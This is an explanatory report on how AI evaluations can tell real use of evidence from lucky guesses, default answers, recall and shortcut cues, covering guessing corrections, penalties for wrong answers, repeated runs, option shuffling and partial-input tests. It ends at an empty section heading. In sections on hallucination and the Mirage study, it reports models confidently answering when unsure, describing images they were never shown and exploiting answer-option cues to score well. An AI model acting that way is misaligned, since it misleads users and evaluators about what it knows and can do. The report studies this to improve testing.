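# Telling Evidence Use from Luck and Default Answers in AI Evaluations

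## Ways an AI model can reach a correct answer

Researchers and companies learn what AI models can do largely by testing them. An evaluation gives a model a set of questions or tasks, compares each response with the one its designers count as correct, and reports the share that match. Readers then take that share as a fact about the model, such as that it understands what it reads, knows some virology, or refuses to help with a crime. This inference is safe only if the model reached its correct answers in roughly the way the designers intended, and often nobody has checked. Models sometimes guess, and they also have habits that can match the answer key by accident. The methods for telling these cases apart come mostly from educational testing, where the concern is about a century old, and from research on language-processing systems, where it became prominent around 2018.

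### One item, four models

Take an invented question from a reading test. The passage runs:

> Divers raised an iron cannon from the harbour last spring, and conservators put it straight into a tank of water. Iron that has lain in the sea is full of salt, and it cracks if it dries with the salt still inside.

Why did the conservators put the cannon in water?

- A. To keep the iron cold
- B. To draw out the salt before the iron dries and cracks
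- C. To soften the old paint
- D. To check it for leaks

Four models answer B. The reading model works it out from the passage. The recalling model ignores the passage and relies on its training text, which covered marine archaeology, so it would give the same answer about any cannon from any harbour. The guessing model picks a letter at random. The longest-option model always picks the option with the most words.

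That last habit is plausible. *Test-Wiseness Clues*, a study sheet for university students from the Academic Enrichment & Support Center, advises that the longest alternative may be the correct one. The advice works when question writers add qualifications to the right answer to make it indisputable.

The rest of this report uses the following terms. An *item* is one test question or task together with its scoring rule. The *key* is the answer that the rule counts as correct (B), and the *distractors* are the wrong options (A, C and D). The *intended evidence* is what the author meant the answer to depend on, here the passage. A model's *default* is the answer it tends to give when it does not use the intended evidence. The guessing model had a *lucky success*, meaning that it would often have been wrong on another try. The longest-option model had a *default-driven success*, meaning that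 its default matched the key, so it would be right on every try.

All four models score one out of one because the scoring rule checks only the answer letter, and all four gave the same letter. Telling the models apart requires more data than these scores provide, and the obvious way to get it is to ask again.

Repeating the question quickly identifies the guesser. With a one-in-four chance each time, it should be right on about 5 tries out of 20, and its chance of being right four times in a row is 1 in 256. If the tester's settings make the output deterministic, however, the model will repeat the same random guess, which looks just like a habit. The longest-option model and the other two all get 20 out of 20. Shuffling the options would catch a model that always answers B, but not one that picks the longest option, because that option is still the longest wherever it appears.

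To catch the longest-option model, the tester has to change which option is longest. Suppose the tester shortens option B to "To draw out the salt" and lengthens option A to "To keep the iron cold until the museum has finished its new gallery". The key is still B, so the longest-option model now fails every time. The original item was *congruent*, meaning that its key agreed with the default, while the reworded item is *incongruent* because its key contradicts the default. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, make the same distinction between "shortcut" and "anti-shortcut" examples. One default they studied was taking the answer from the first sentence of the passage. Whether an item is congruent depends on the default being tested, so the reworded item defeats a habit of choosing the longest option but would reward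 a habit of choosing B.

The recalling model passes all of these checks. Evaluators need a passage that departs from common knowledge to distinguish it from the reading model. An example is a passage in which the salt came out years ago and the conservators have put the cannon in the tank to check it for leaks. With the original four options, the correct answer is now D, but the recalling model still answers B.

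| Model | Original item, one try | Original item, 20 tries | Longest option now wrong, 20 tries | Passage changed so that D is the key, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Recalling | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Guessing | 1 (by luck) | about 5 | about 5 | about 5 |
| Longest-option | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Real models don't always fit the table neatly. A model that uses the evidence will still get some items wrong through a *slip*, an error on an item it is well able to answer. Slips make a model's results inconsistent, so they are easy to mistake for guessing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question. Some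 of the single-try successes may have been luck, but occasional slips could account for much of a drop this size, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four tries in a row right only about 89% of the time. Repeating questions can therefore show that a model is inconsistent, but not whether the cause is lucky successes or slips. A model can also guess on one item and use the evidence on the next.

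### What counts as the intended evidence

Whether recall is a fault in the cannon item depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the same question appeared without a passage in an exam on conservation, the examiner would want the model to recall the answer, but in a reading test, recall means that the item has failed to measure reading. Testers therefore need to state the claim that the score will support before they can say whether a model succeeded in the intended way. Choosing the longest option is a fault in almost any test, since hardly anyone wants to measure a preference for long sentences.

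In psychology, *construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is said to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl and to a long-standing problem in psychology. Researchers can't observe a personality trait directly, so they must argue that their questionnaire tracks it. AI evaluation has a similar problem. As Kearns points out, users care much more about whether a system can do mathematics than about how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

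About half of benchmark papers make that argument. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, which cannot distinguish between the four models above. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages should be treated as rough.

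### Horses, students and crowd workers

The best-known example of reaching right answers by the wrong route is Hans, a horse that the German mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran the experiments that settled how Hans did it, and his account of them in *Clever Hans* still reads well as a manual.

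Pfungst mainly varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When asked for the number on a card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner had also seen the card, but in 8% of 49 tests if nobody present had seen it. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort could not explain the failures. The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number.

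Two smaller details are relevant to AI testing. Hans tended to tap three whatever the question, so when he correctly answered "3" in a memory test, Pfungst gave this default-driven success very little weight. Pfungst also ran tests with an earlier set of blinders that were too small. In 39 of 108 of these tests, he could not tell whether Hans had managed to peek, and Hans was right in 72% of those doubtful tests. Anyone who had counted them as tests in which Hans could not see would have concluded that he needed no visual cue. Withholding evidence is a valid test only if the subject really has no access to it.

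Students can score on multiple-choice tests by guessing, and by the 1920s psychologists were arguing about whether to deduct marks for wrong answers. The usual remedy, which Frary (1988) explains for teachers in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, is to subtract a proportion of the wrong answers from the number right. Its simplest justification assumes that a student either knows the answer or picks at random. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". Students have partial knowledge and use it to rule options out. An Educational Testing Service review, *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, also listed a tendency to favour certain answer positions among the things that weaken the mathematical model. By 1965, skill at using a test's format to score well was known as test-wiseness.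 In the definition that Citizendium's *Test wiseness* reproduces, this skill is logically independent of knowing the subject. Later models loosened the random-guess assumption by giving each question its own guessing parameter.

In natural language inference, a language-processing task, a system sees two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the largest datasets, producing one of each kind for every premise they saw. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, even though the task makes no sense without the premise. The classifier got 67% right on SNLI, the Stanford dataset, where always giving the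 most common label would get 34%.

When asked to write something false, the workers tended to use "nobody", "never" and "no". When asked for something that might be true, they added a purpose or a reason. This made neutral hypotheses longer than the others, so a model could use sentence length as a cue, as the longest-option model does. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and on six of them beat the score from always choosing the most common label. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, found the bias in SNLI independently. Poliak and colleagues argued that a system that judges a hypothesis from knowledge of the world is at least understanding language, even if that is not the spirit of the task, but that a system that has learned a dataset's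 statistical quirks is harder to defend.

These results are old, and the classifiers were tiny by current standards and learned their cues from the datasets' training portions. But *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) still reports such cues in inference datasets that language models wrote, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a training method designed to counter them.

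### Could pass without the evidence, or did

A classifier that gets 67% without the premise shows that many items can be answered correctly without the intended evidence. It doesn't show that the leading systems ignore the premise, because a model given the whole item may use the evidence even when it doesn't have to.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models rely on clues in the hypothesis. They split the SNLI test set into items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and items that it got wrong, and ran three strong systems of the day on each part. The best system scored 93% on the first part and 73% on the second, and they concluded that such systems rely heavily on the clues. The gap is suggestive, but the items without easy clues may also be harder in other ways, in which case a system that read every premise would show a gap too.

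A more direct test changes the evidence and leaves the clue in place. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, picked items that simple models had got right, mostly by using such clues. They rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct, and left the hypothesis and its clues unchanged. A system that used only the hypothesis would keep giving the old label and score close to zero. RoBERTa, a standard language model of the period, was trained on data containing these clues, but it still averaged about 73% on the 300 rewritten SNLI items, against 91% on the ordinary test, so it was mostly using the premise. The paper's title slightly overstates this result, because accuracy was only 42% on items rewritten from neutral to entailment. A follow-up across more tasks and datasets, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness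 to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

A poor score without the evidence doesn't show that an item is free of shortcuts. Srikanth and Rudinger note that a hypothesis-only classifier can do poorly on a dataset that still contains other shortcuts. A stronger model may also find a cue that a weaker one missed.

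## Correcting scores for chance guessing

A tester who has only a total score can still estimate how much of it came from guessing, given an assumption about how the model guesses. Suppose that each item has *k* options, and that a model solves a share *s* of the items and picks at random on the rest. It will be right on 1/*k* of the items it can't solve, so its overall share of correct answers, *p*, is

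p = s + (1 − s)/k

Rearranging this for *s* gives the classical correction for guessing:

s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With four options, a model that gets 70% right has a corrected score of (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. On a 100-item test, that means it solved 60 items, guessed on the other 40 and got 10 of those right. Subtracting a third of the 30 wrong answers from the 70 right ones also gives 60. This is the teachers' rule of deducting a proportion of the wrong answers, with the proportion set at 1/(*k* − 1).

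The correction is right only on average. A model that guesses on 40 items will get between 7 and 13 of them right about four times in five, which puts its corrected score between 56 and 64. The correction also doesn't change the models' ranking if every model answers every item, because a higher raw score then always gives a higher corrected score.

### When guesses are not random

The formula depends on guesses being uniform, meaning that a model picks each option equally often when it can't solve an item. A model with a default doesn't do this. Let *g* be the share of unsolved items on which the model's answer happens to match the key. The general formula is then

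s = (p − g) / (1 − g)

and the classical correction is the special case in which *g* equals 1/*k*. If the default is right on half of the items the model can't solve, the same 70% means that it solved only (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50, or 40%.

| Share of unsolved items answered correctly anyway (g) | Share solved by a model that scores 70% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 25% (random guessing, four options) | 60% |
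| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 70% | 0% |

*g* can also fall below chance. Good question writers choose distractors that attract people who don't know the answer, and a model that picks them scores lower than random guessing would. The classical correction then subtracts too much from the model's score.

A score of 70% is therefore compatible with any solved share from zero to 70%, and the correction gives 60% only because the tester assumed a value for *g*. A wrong assumption can put models in the wrong order. Suppose one model solves 40% of the items and its default answer is right on half of the rest, while another solves 50% and guesses at random on the rest. They score 70% and 62.5%, which the correction turns into 60% and 50%, so the model that solved less still ranks higher.

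Partial knowledge affects the arithmetic in the same way as a default. A model that rules out two of four options and picks randomly between the others will guess correctly half the time, on average. *Modeling person guessing as a random effect* (2026), a psychometric simulation study, separates random guessing from ability-based guessing, where abler test-takers do better because they can eliminate more options. It also gives each test-taker an individual tendency to guess, whereas older psychometric models have a guessing parameter for each item. This approach outperformed an older model, but on data simulated from the study's own model, so the result doesn't show that real test-takers behave this way. In AI testing, this would mean that two models can have different values of *g* on the same test. A total score isn't enough to find those values, but matched pairs of items are one way to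 do it.

### Penalties for wrong answers

The correction adjusts scores after the test, but a scoring rule can also discourage guessing in advance if the model is allowed to decline. For a question with *k* options, the traditional rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a blank and −1/(*k* − 1) for a wrong answer. With four options, a blind guess has a 1/4 chance of gaining a point and a 3/4 chance of losing a third of a point, so it gains nothing on average. A model that can rule out one wrong option still gains an average of 1/9 of a point by guessing among the other three.

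A tester who wants a model to answer only when it is fairly sure can choose a confidence threshold, *t*, and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). A model that has a probability *q* of being right then expects to gain

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, a threshold of 75% requires 3 points, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. The traditional penalty is the case where *t* is 1/*k*.

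Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring has no penalty for wrong answers, so its threshold is zero and any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argues that this helps to explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. Most influential benchmarks score answers this way, so a model that guesses when unsure outscores one that admits uncertainty, and developers want their models to score well. The paper proposes that benchmarks should penalise errors and state the threshold in the instructions.

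The arithmetic behind this argument is sound, but how much of a particular model's guessing comes from benchmark scoring is an empirical question. A penalty for wrong answers works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right reasonably well and acts on that estimate. A model that is 90% confident but right half the time will answer when it should decline, regardless of the instructions.

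### How often leading models answer when they don't know

Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, built AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, to address this problem. When it launched the test, the firm also argued that scoring without penalties encourages models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). It made an exception for work such as coding, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. All but three of the models it tested at launch were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one on a difficult question.

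Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines two relevant figures that the current version reports. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves refusals at zero. It ranges from −100 to 100, with zero meaning equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This amounts to a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%.

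Hallucination rates differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also at maximum effort. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest of any model, at 4%.

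The October figures also show how much the choice of penalty matters. In the table below, the wrong-answer shares, the last column and Claude Opus 5.5's share of correct answers are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Net score (penalty of 1) | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | 48 | about 13 |
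| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% | 54 | about 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | 46 | about 42 |

Claude Opus 5.5 got the most answers right and would rank first under right-or-wrong scoring. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it falls behind Gemini 4 Carbon, and with a penalty of 3 points, it falls far behind both Gemini models. No single ranking is correct for every use, because the penalty reflects how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and that depends on what the model is for. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its general index of model ability and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%.

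The hallucination rate counts a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis describes it roughly as the share of unknown questions on which a model guesses, but some wrong answers come from facts that the model learned wrongly and would have stated with full confidence. The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, because they are scored as correct. A more knowledgeable model fails to answer fewer questions correctly, and those questions are probably harder.

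Readers also can't compare hallucination rates from different sources. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model a rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. Artificial Analysis' figure for that model is 50%. The gap is too large to be noise, so OpenAI and Artificial Analysis must be measuring different things.

### Asking the same question again

Penalties for wrong answers work only if the model can decline to answer. If it has to answer, the tester can repeat the question instead. A model guessing at random among *k* options has a 1/*k* chance of being right each time, so its chance of being right *n* times in a row is (1/*k*)ⁿ. With four options and four tries, that is 1 in 256, as in the cannon item. On the 100-item test, a model that guesses on 40 items would get about 10 of them right on one run, but it would have only about a 15% chance of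 getting even one of the 40 right on all four runs.

This removes luck without a formula for a pure guesser, but it works less well for other kinds of model. Consider three models that each score 70% on one run of the 100-item test. The first solves 60 items and guesses on the other 40. The second can solve 74 but gets 5% of its attempts at those wrong, and it always gets the other 26 wrong. The third solves 40, and its default answer matches the key on half of the other 60.

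| Model | Items it can solve | Right on one run | Classical correction | Right on all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on the rest | 60 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Slips on 5% of attempts | 74 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Has a default that matches half of the rest | 40 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

Requiring four correct runs gives the best score to the model that can solve the fewest items. It also can't distinguish the model that guesses from the one that slips, although they differ by 14 items. Counting successes on each item is more informative, given enough runs. Over 20 runs, the guesser would be right about 5 times on each item it can't solve, while the model that slips would be right about 19 times on each item it can. Counts in between are harder to interpret. If a model gets an item right in 10 of 20 runs, it could have narrowed the options to two and guessed between them, or it could have a sound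 method that often went wrong.

In Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of questions that most people find easy, Kelly and colleagues measured consistency by grouping questions into families of four closely related variants. The top five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently, with an average of 85.8%. Given four chances, the same models solved every family at least once. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rates of solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

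Luck probably explains little of this for the top models, since many of the questions are hard to guess. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and the answer is a list of five colours. Even with six colours to choose from, a random list would be right once in 7,776 tries. A model that gets this right on some tries and wrong on others can almost certainly work out the answer but sometimes makes mistakes. A lucky guess of "4" is quite possible on another question, which asks how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them.

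How Kelly and colleagues chose their questions also affects what the 85.8% means. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The benchmark concentrates on questions where models are unreliable, so its results would exaggerate how often the same models fail easy questions in general.

Other testers have built repetition into their headline scores. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reasoning about scientific images, each model attempts 161 tasks three times. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%, which matches the share of tasks it got right on all three attempts (103 of 161). Models that solved similar numbers of tasks at least once differed much more in how consistently they solved them.

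Repeating a question helps only if the runs can come out differently, and a model's settings don't reliably show whether they will. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) gave several models two-option questions about invented words, three times each. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer all three times on only 32% of the items in one experiment and 36% in another. Random guessing would produce three matching answers on 25% of items. According to the study, models running in the cloud vary between runs even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Testers should measure this variation before they treat four matching answers as four separate pieces of evidence.

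Consistent answers can also come from a fixed leaning toward certain answers. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared models with people on personality questionnaires, which have no answer key. People gave the same answer to a duplicated item about 73% of the time. A model called Scout did so about 93% of the time, yet it contradicted itself on about 21% of the items that describe opposite traits. Duplicated items alone would have made Scout look more dependable than a person and would have missed these contradictions.

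### Shuffling the options

Reordering the options is an easy way to test whether a model favors one answer position. Suppose the model that solves 40 of the 100 items picks C whenever it can't solve an item, and C is the correct answer to half of the other 60. It scores 70%. The tester then runs the test four times, rotating the options so that each correct answer appears once in each position. The model gets the 40 solved items right in every run, but each of the others in only one run out of four. Its average falls to 55%, which the classical correction lowers to 40%, the share of items it actually solves.

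The correction worked in this example even though the model's guesses were never uniform. Shuffling made the position of the correct answer random, so always guessing the same position was right as often as guessing at random. Position bias of this kind can distort scores on any multiple-choice test that neither spreads its correct answers evenly across positions nor shuffles them. Shuffling also reveals the bias, because a model that picks C in every order is not responding to the content of the options.

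Shuffling doesn't help with a default tied to an option's content. If the same model picks the longest option when it is stuck, and the longest option is correct on half of those 60 items, it will score 70% however the options are ordered. The corrected score will still be 60%, and the true figure 40%. AA-Symmetry, one of the tests in Artificial Analysis' Decision Index, goes beyond shuffling by checking whether a model's decision also holds when the options are reworded or the question is negated.

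*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) shows how to measure the effects of position and content separately. Fitch gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and labelled one as the more recent to test how much the label mattered. Each pair of words appeared in four versions, covering both orders of the documents and both ways of assigning the label.

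Two versions would not have been enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model has a built-in bias of 1.0 towards "Waterfall", the "recent" label adds 0.8 to whichever word carries it, and coming first adds 0.5. With the label on "Waterfall", the model's overall lean towards that word is 2.3 when it comes first and 1.3 when it comes second. Averaging the two cancels the effect of order and gives 1.8, but more than half of this comes from the built-in bias rather than the label. With the label on "Agile", the average lean towards "Waterfall" is 0.2. Half the difference between 1.8 and 0.2 is 0.8, the true effect of the label.

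The real model favoured the document it read first in all ten of Fitch's conditions. Coming first multiplied the odds of choosing a word by about 1.2 to 2.4 compared with a neutral position, depending on the wording. When labels and position competed directly, labels had about four times the effect of position. The study covers one small model and 13 pairs of words, and it concerns the order of documents, so its design can be applied to answer options, but its effect sizes can't be assumed to hold for them.

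## Testing models with the evidence removed

A *partial-input test* measures how much of a score a model could earn while ignoring the intended evidence. The tester withholds part of each item, such as the passage, the image or the question, and has the model answer anyway. Any score above chance comes from something other than the withheld part. Shuffling the options or repeating the question can't measure this, because both leave the item's content intact.

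If the tester withholds the passage about the cannon, the reading model's accuracy falls to chance. The other two models still answer B, the recalling model from its training data on marine archaeology and the longest-option model because B has the most words.

### Running the test

The tester first chooses what to withhold, and this choice can change the result. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. Without the picture, all seven fell to about chance. But when the researchers blacked out only the object's pixels, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered that the object was there 90% of the time, compared with 96% for the intact picture. Covering the whole rectangle around the object, which also hides its outline, lowered this to 74%. POPE therefore requires a picture, but often not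 the part that the question is about, and removing the whole picture can't reveal this.

When the evidence is removed, everything else should stay the same, including the wording, the model's settings and the instruction to pick an answer. If the model declines to answer, the test doesn't show its default. The result can also depend on the settings. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved only 2 of the 85 items in the *ActiveVision* benchmark without the images. That run used no reasoning effort, and at that setting the model did no better with the images. With the images and its highest effort, it solved 9. The low score without images rules out easy guesses, but the model might still be able to work out some answers from the questions if it reasoned at length.

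The tester then compares the result with chance and with the same model's score on the full items. Chance isn't always one divided by the number of options. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models only the four answer options from Ukrainian judicial exam questions. On one set of 8,128 items, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, apparently well above the 25% expected by chance. But it picked A 92% of the time, and A was correct on 29% of the items. To account for this, Ovcharov multiplied the share of the model's answers in each position by the share of correct answers in that position, then added the products. By this calculation, Llama's position preferences alone would have produced a score of 28.7%, only 0.5 percentage points below its actual score.

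Comparisons with the full score need a similar correction. A model that falls from 90% to 25%, the chance rate on a four-option test, has lost everything the evidence gave it but only 72% of its accuracy. A model can therefore keep 28% of its score even when the questions can't be answered better than chance without the evidence.

### Answering without the passage or the question

Ordinary cues can help a model answer reading test questions without the passage. In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) trained systems on three datasets with the passages left out. The systems scored above 50% on each, where chance was 25%. One question asks for the name of Mina's sister, so a reader can rule out "David" without the passage.

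Liusie and colleagues also measured the problem for each question. They calculated the entropy *H* (a measure of uncertainty, in bits) of the probabilities that the system gave to the options, and converted it into an "effective number of options", 2ᴴ. This is 4 when the system gives all four options equal probability and 1 when it is certain of one. Three graduate students then answered without the passages. They got 92% right on the 100 questions where the system had been most certain and 32% on the 100 where it had been least certain, which shows that people could also use the cues in the questions.

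Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer options from three popular benchmarks, without the questions. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model beat the score from always choosing the most common correct letter, by as much as 33 percentage points.

The researchers then tried to find out how the models answered without seeing the question. Memorisation seemed unlikely, because the models did little better than the baseline when they saw the question with blank or identical options, a test they could pass only by remembering the answer letter. The models often scored lower when they judged each option separately than when they saw the options together, so they were probably comparing options. Another possible explanation was that the models could infer the missing question. When LLaMA-2 had to write a likely question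 and answer it, it wrote an answerable question and chose the correct option in 43 cases on one benchmark. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original.

Newer models do this more often. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on three benchmarks, with and without step-by-step reasoning. When models saw only the answer options, reasoning improved the score in just 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning added little. Some of the reasoning described shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. When models inferred a question on ARC, a school science test, it matched the original 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they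 didn't.

Reconstructing the question from the answer options, like recall in the cannon item, is fair in a science exam but defeats the purpose of a reading test. An options-only score can't distinguish reconstruction from shallow tricks, so *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, also prompts the model to guess the missing question.

Prompting a model shows which cues it happens to use. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, without the question or any image. They then tested it on questions outside its training data from two benchmarks with ten options per question. It scored 51% on MMMU-Pro and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where it had scored 23% before the training.

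The MMLU-Pro result suggests that adding options does not always fix a test. Its developers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra distractors for MMLU, an older four-option test. This lowered the chance score from 25% to 10%, but the trained model scored slightly above the 39% it had reached on MMLU, presumably because the machine-written distractors are recognisable. These scores show that right and wrong options differ in ways a model can learn.

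### Answering questions about missing images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that models asked about an image they haven't been given usually describe one anyway. For example, when asked to estimate the size of a crowd in a nonexistent photograph, Gemini 3 Pro answered that there were ninety-eight people. The researchers wrote 200 such questions in 20 categories. On average, the models they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, and common evaluation instructions raised this to 90–100% for most of them.

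This behaviour makes it easy to run a partial-input test without the model detecting it. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, using the same prompts with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Medical benchmarks were generally the worst affected.

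These percentages include points that a model could get by guessing. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, and 43.8% without the images, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. The questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20%. GPT-5.1 kept 57% of its points above that level, which is still far too much for a test of vision.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model on 100,000 public questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. The model had only 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On questions held back from training, it beat every leading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison with radiologists is a little unfair, since they hadn't studied 100,000 questions by the same test makers. But because the model scored this well without seeing any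 X-rays, a high score on this benchmark doesn't establish that a model can read them.

Test makers often look for items that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with silently removing the image, and GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher with silent removal in 23 subjects, lower in 5, and the same in 2. Asking for a guess would therefore have missed some of these items.

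They suggest that the model works in two modes and picks up hidden patterns only when it behaves as though the image were there. That is possible, but they tested only one model and didn't examine its internal workings. Ovcharov found a smaller effect with text. Describing the task as guessing lowered GPT-5.6's options-only score from 52% to 48% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 34% to 33%, although the original prompt had also told the models that the question was hidden. Whatever the explanation, a tester who wants to know how much a model can do without the evidence should try several wordings and take the highest score seriously.

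### What a high score without the evidence implies

The main objection to all these results, as with the hypothesis-only classifiers, is that a model may use the evidence even if it can answer without it.

GPT-5.1's scores on MicroVQA, 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, are consistent with a wide range of evidence use. The *evidence-use rate*, *u*, is the share of items on which the intended evidence determined the answer, counting only correct answers for now. If the model ignores the image whenever it can answer without it, *u* is the difference between the two scores, 17.7%. If it relies on the image for every correct answer, including those it could have given without it, *u* is 61.5%. The partial-input test provides a useful lower limit but doesn't show where in this range the true rate lies.

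In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) analysed the standard way of training models to answer questions about images, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. They proved that when images add little to what the question already reveals about the answer, the best model that ignores images has an average penalty only slightly higher than that of the best model overall. The gap equals the *conditional mutual information*, the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known.

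For example, suppose the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" 95% of the time, and the image always shows which answer is correct. The gap is then 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. Training on many questions with such lopsided answers gives a model relatively little incentive to use the image. This argument only concerns incentives, so a model trained this way may still learn to use images well.

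Tests on text are more reassuring. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises had already shown that a model could mostly use evidence it didn't need. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, looked for the same thing in multiple-choice tests. They searched six commonsense datasets for questions whose correct answers could be plausible wrong answers to each other, and built 820 items in which two questions share the same two options but have different correct answers. A model that looked only at the options would get one of each pair right and score 50%.

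If some models had ranked high because of cues in the options, they should have ranked lower on these items. None of the 12 models dropped markedly, and the rankings on the original and new items had a Kendall's tau of about 0.9, where 1 means the same order. This is good evidence that the leading models weren't simply better at exploiting cues in the options. It is weaker evidence that no model exploited them, because the order would also stay the same if all the models relied on them to a similar extent. The models are also old now, and questions with two options are easier to guess than most of the originals.

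Models can also use evidence partially. When Lan and colleagues blacked out an object, models often still answered "yes", but the probability they gave to "yes" fell relative to "no". The object had contributed to the answer without being decisive. Accuracy doesn't measure this effect when the answer stays the same.

### Removing the items that models can answer blind

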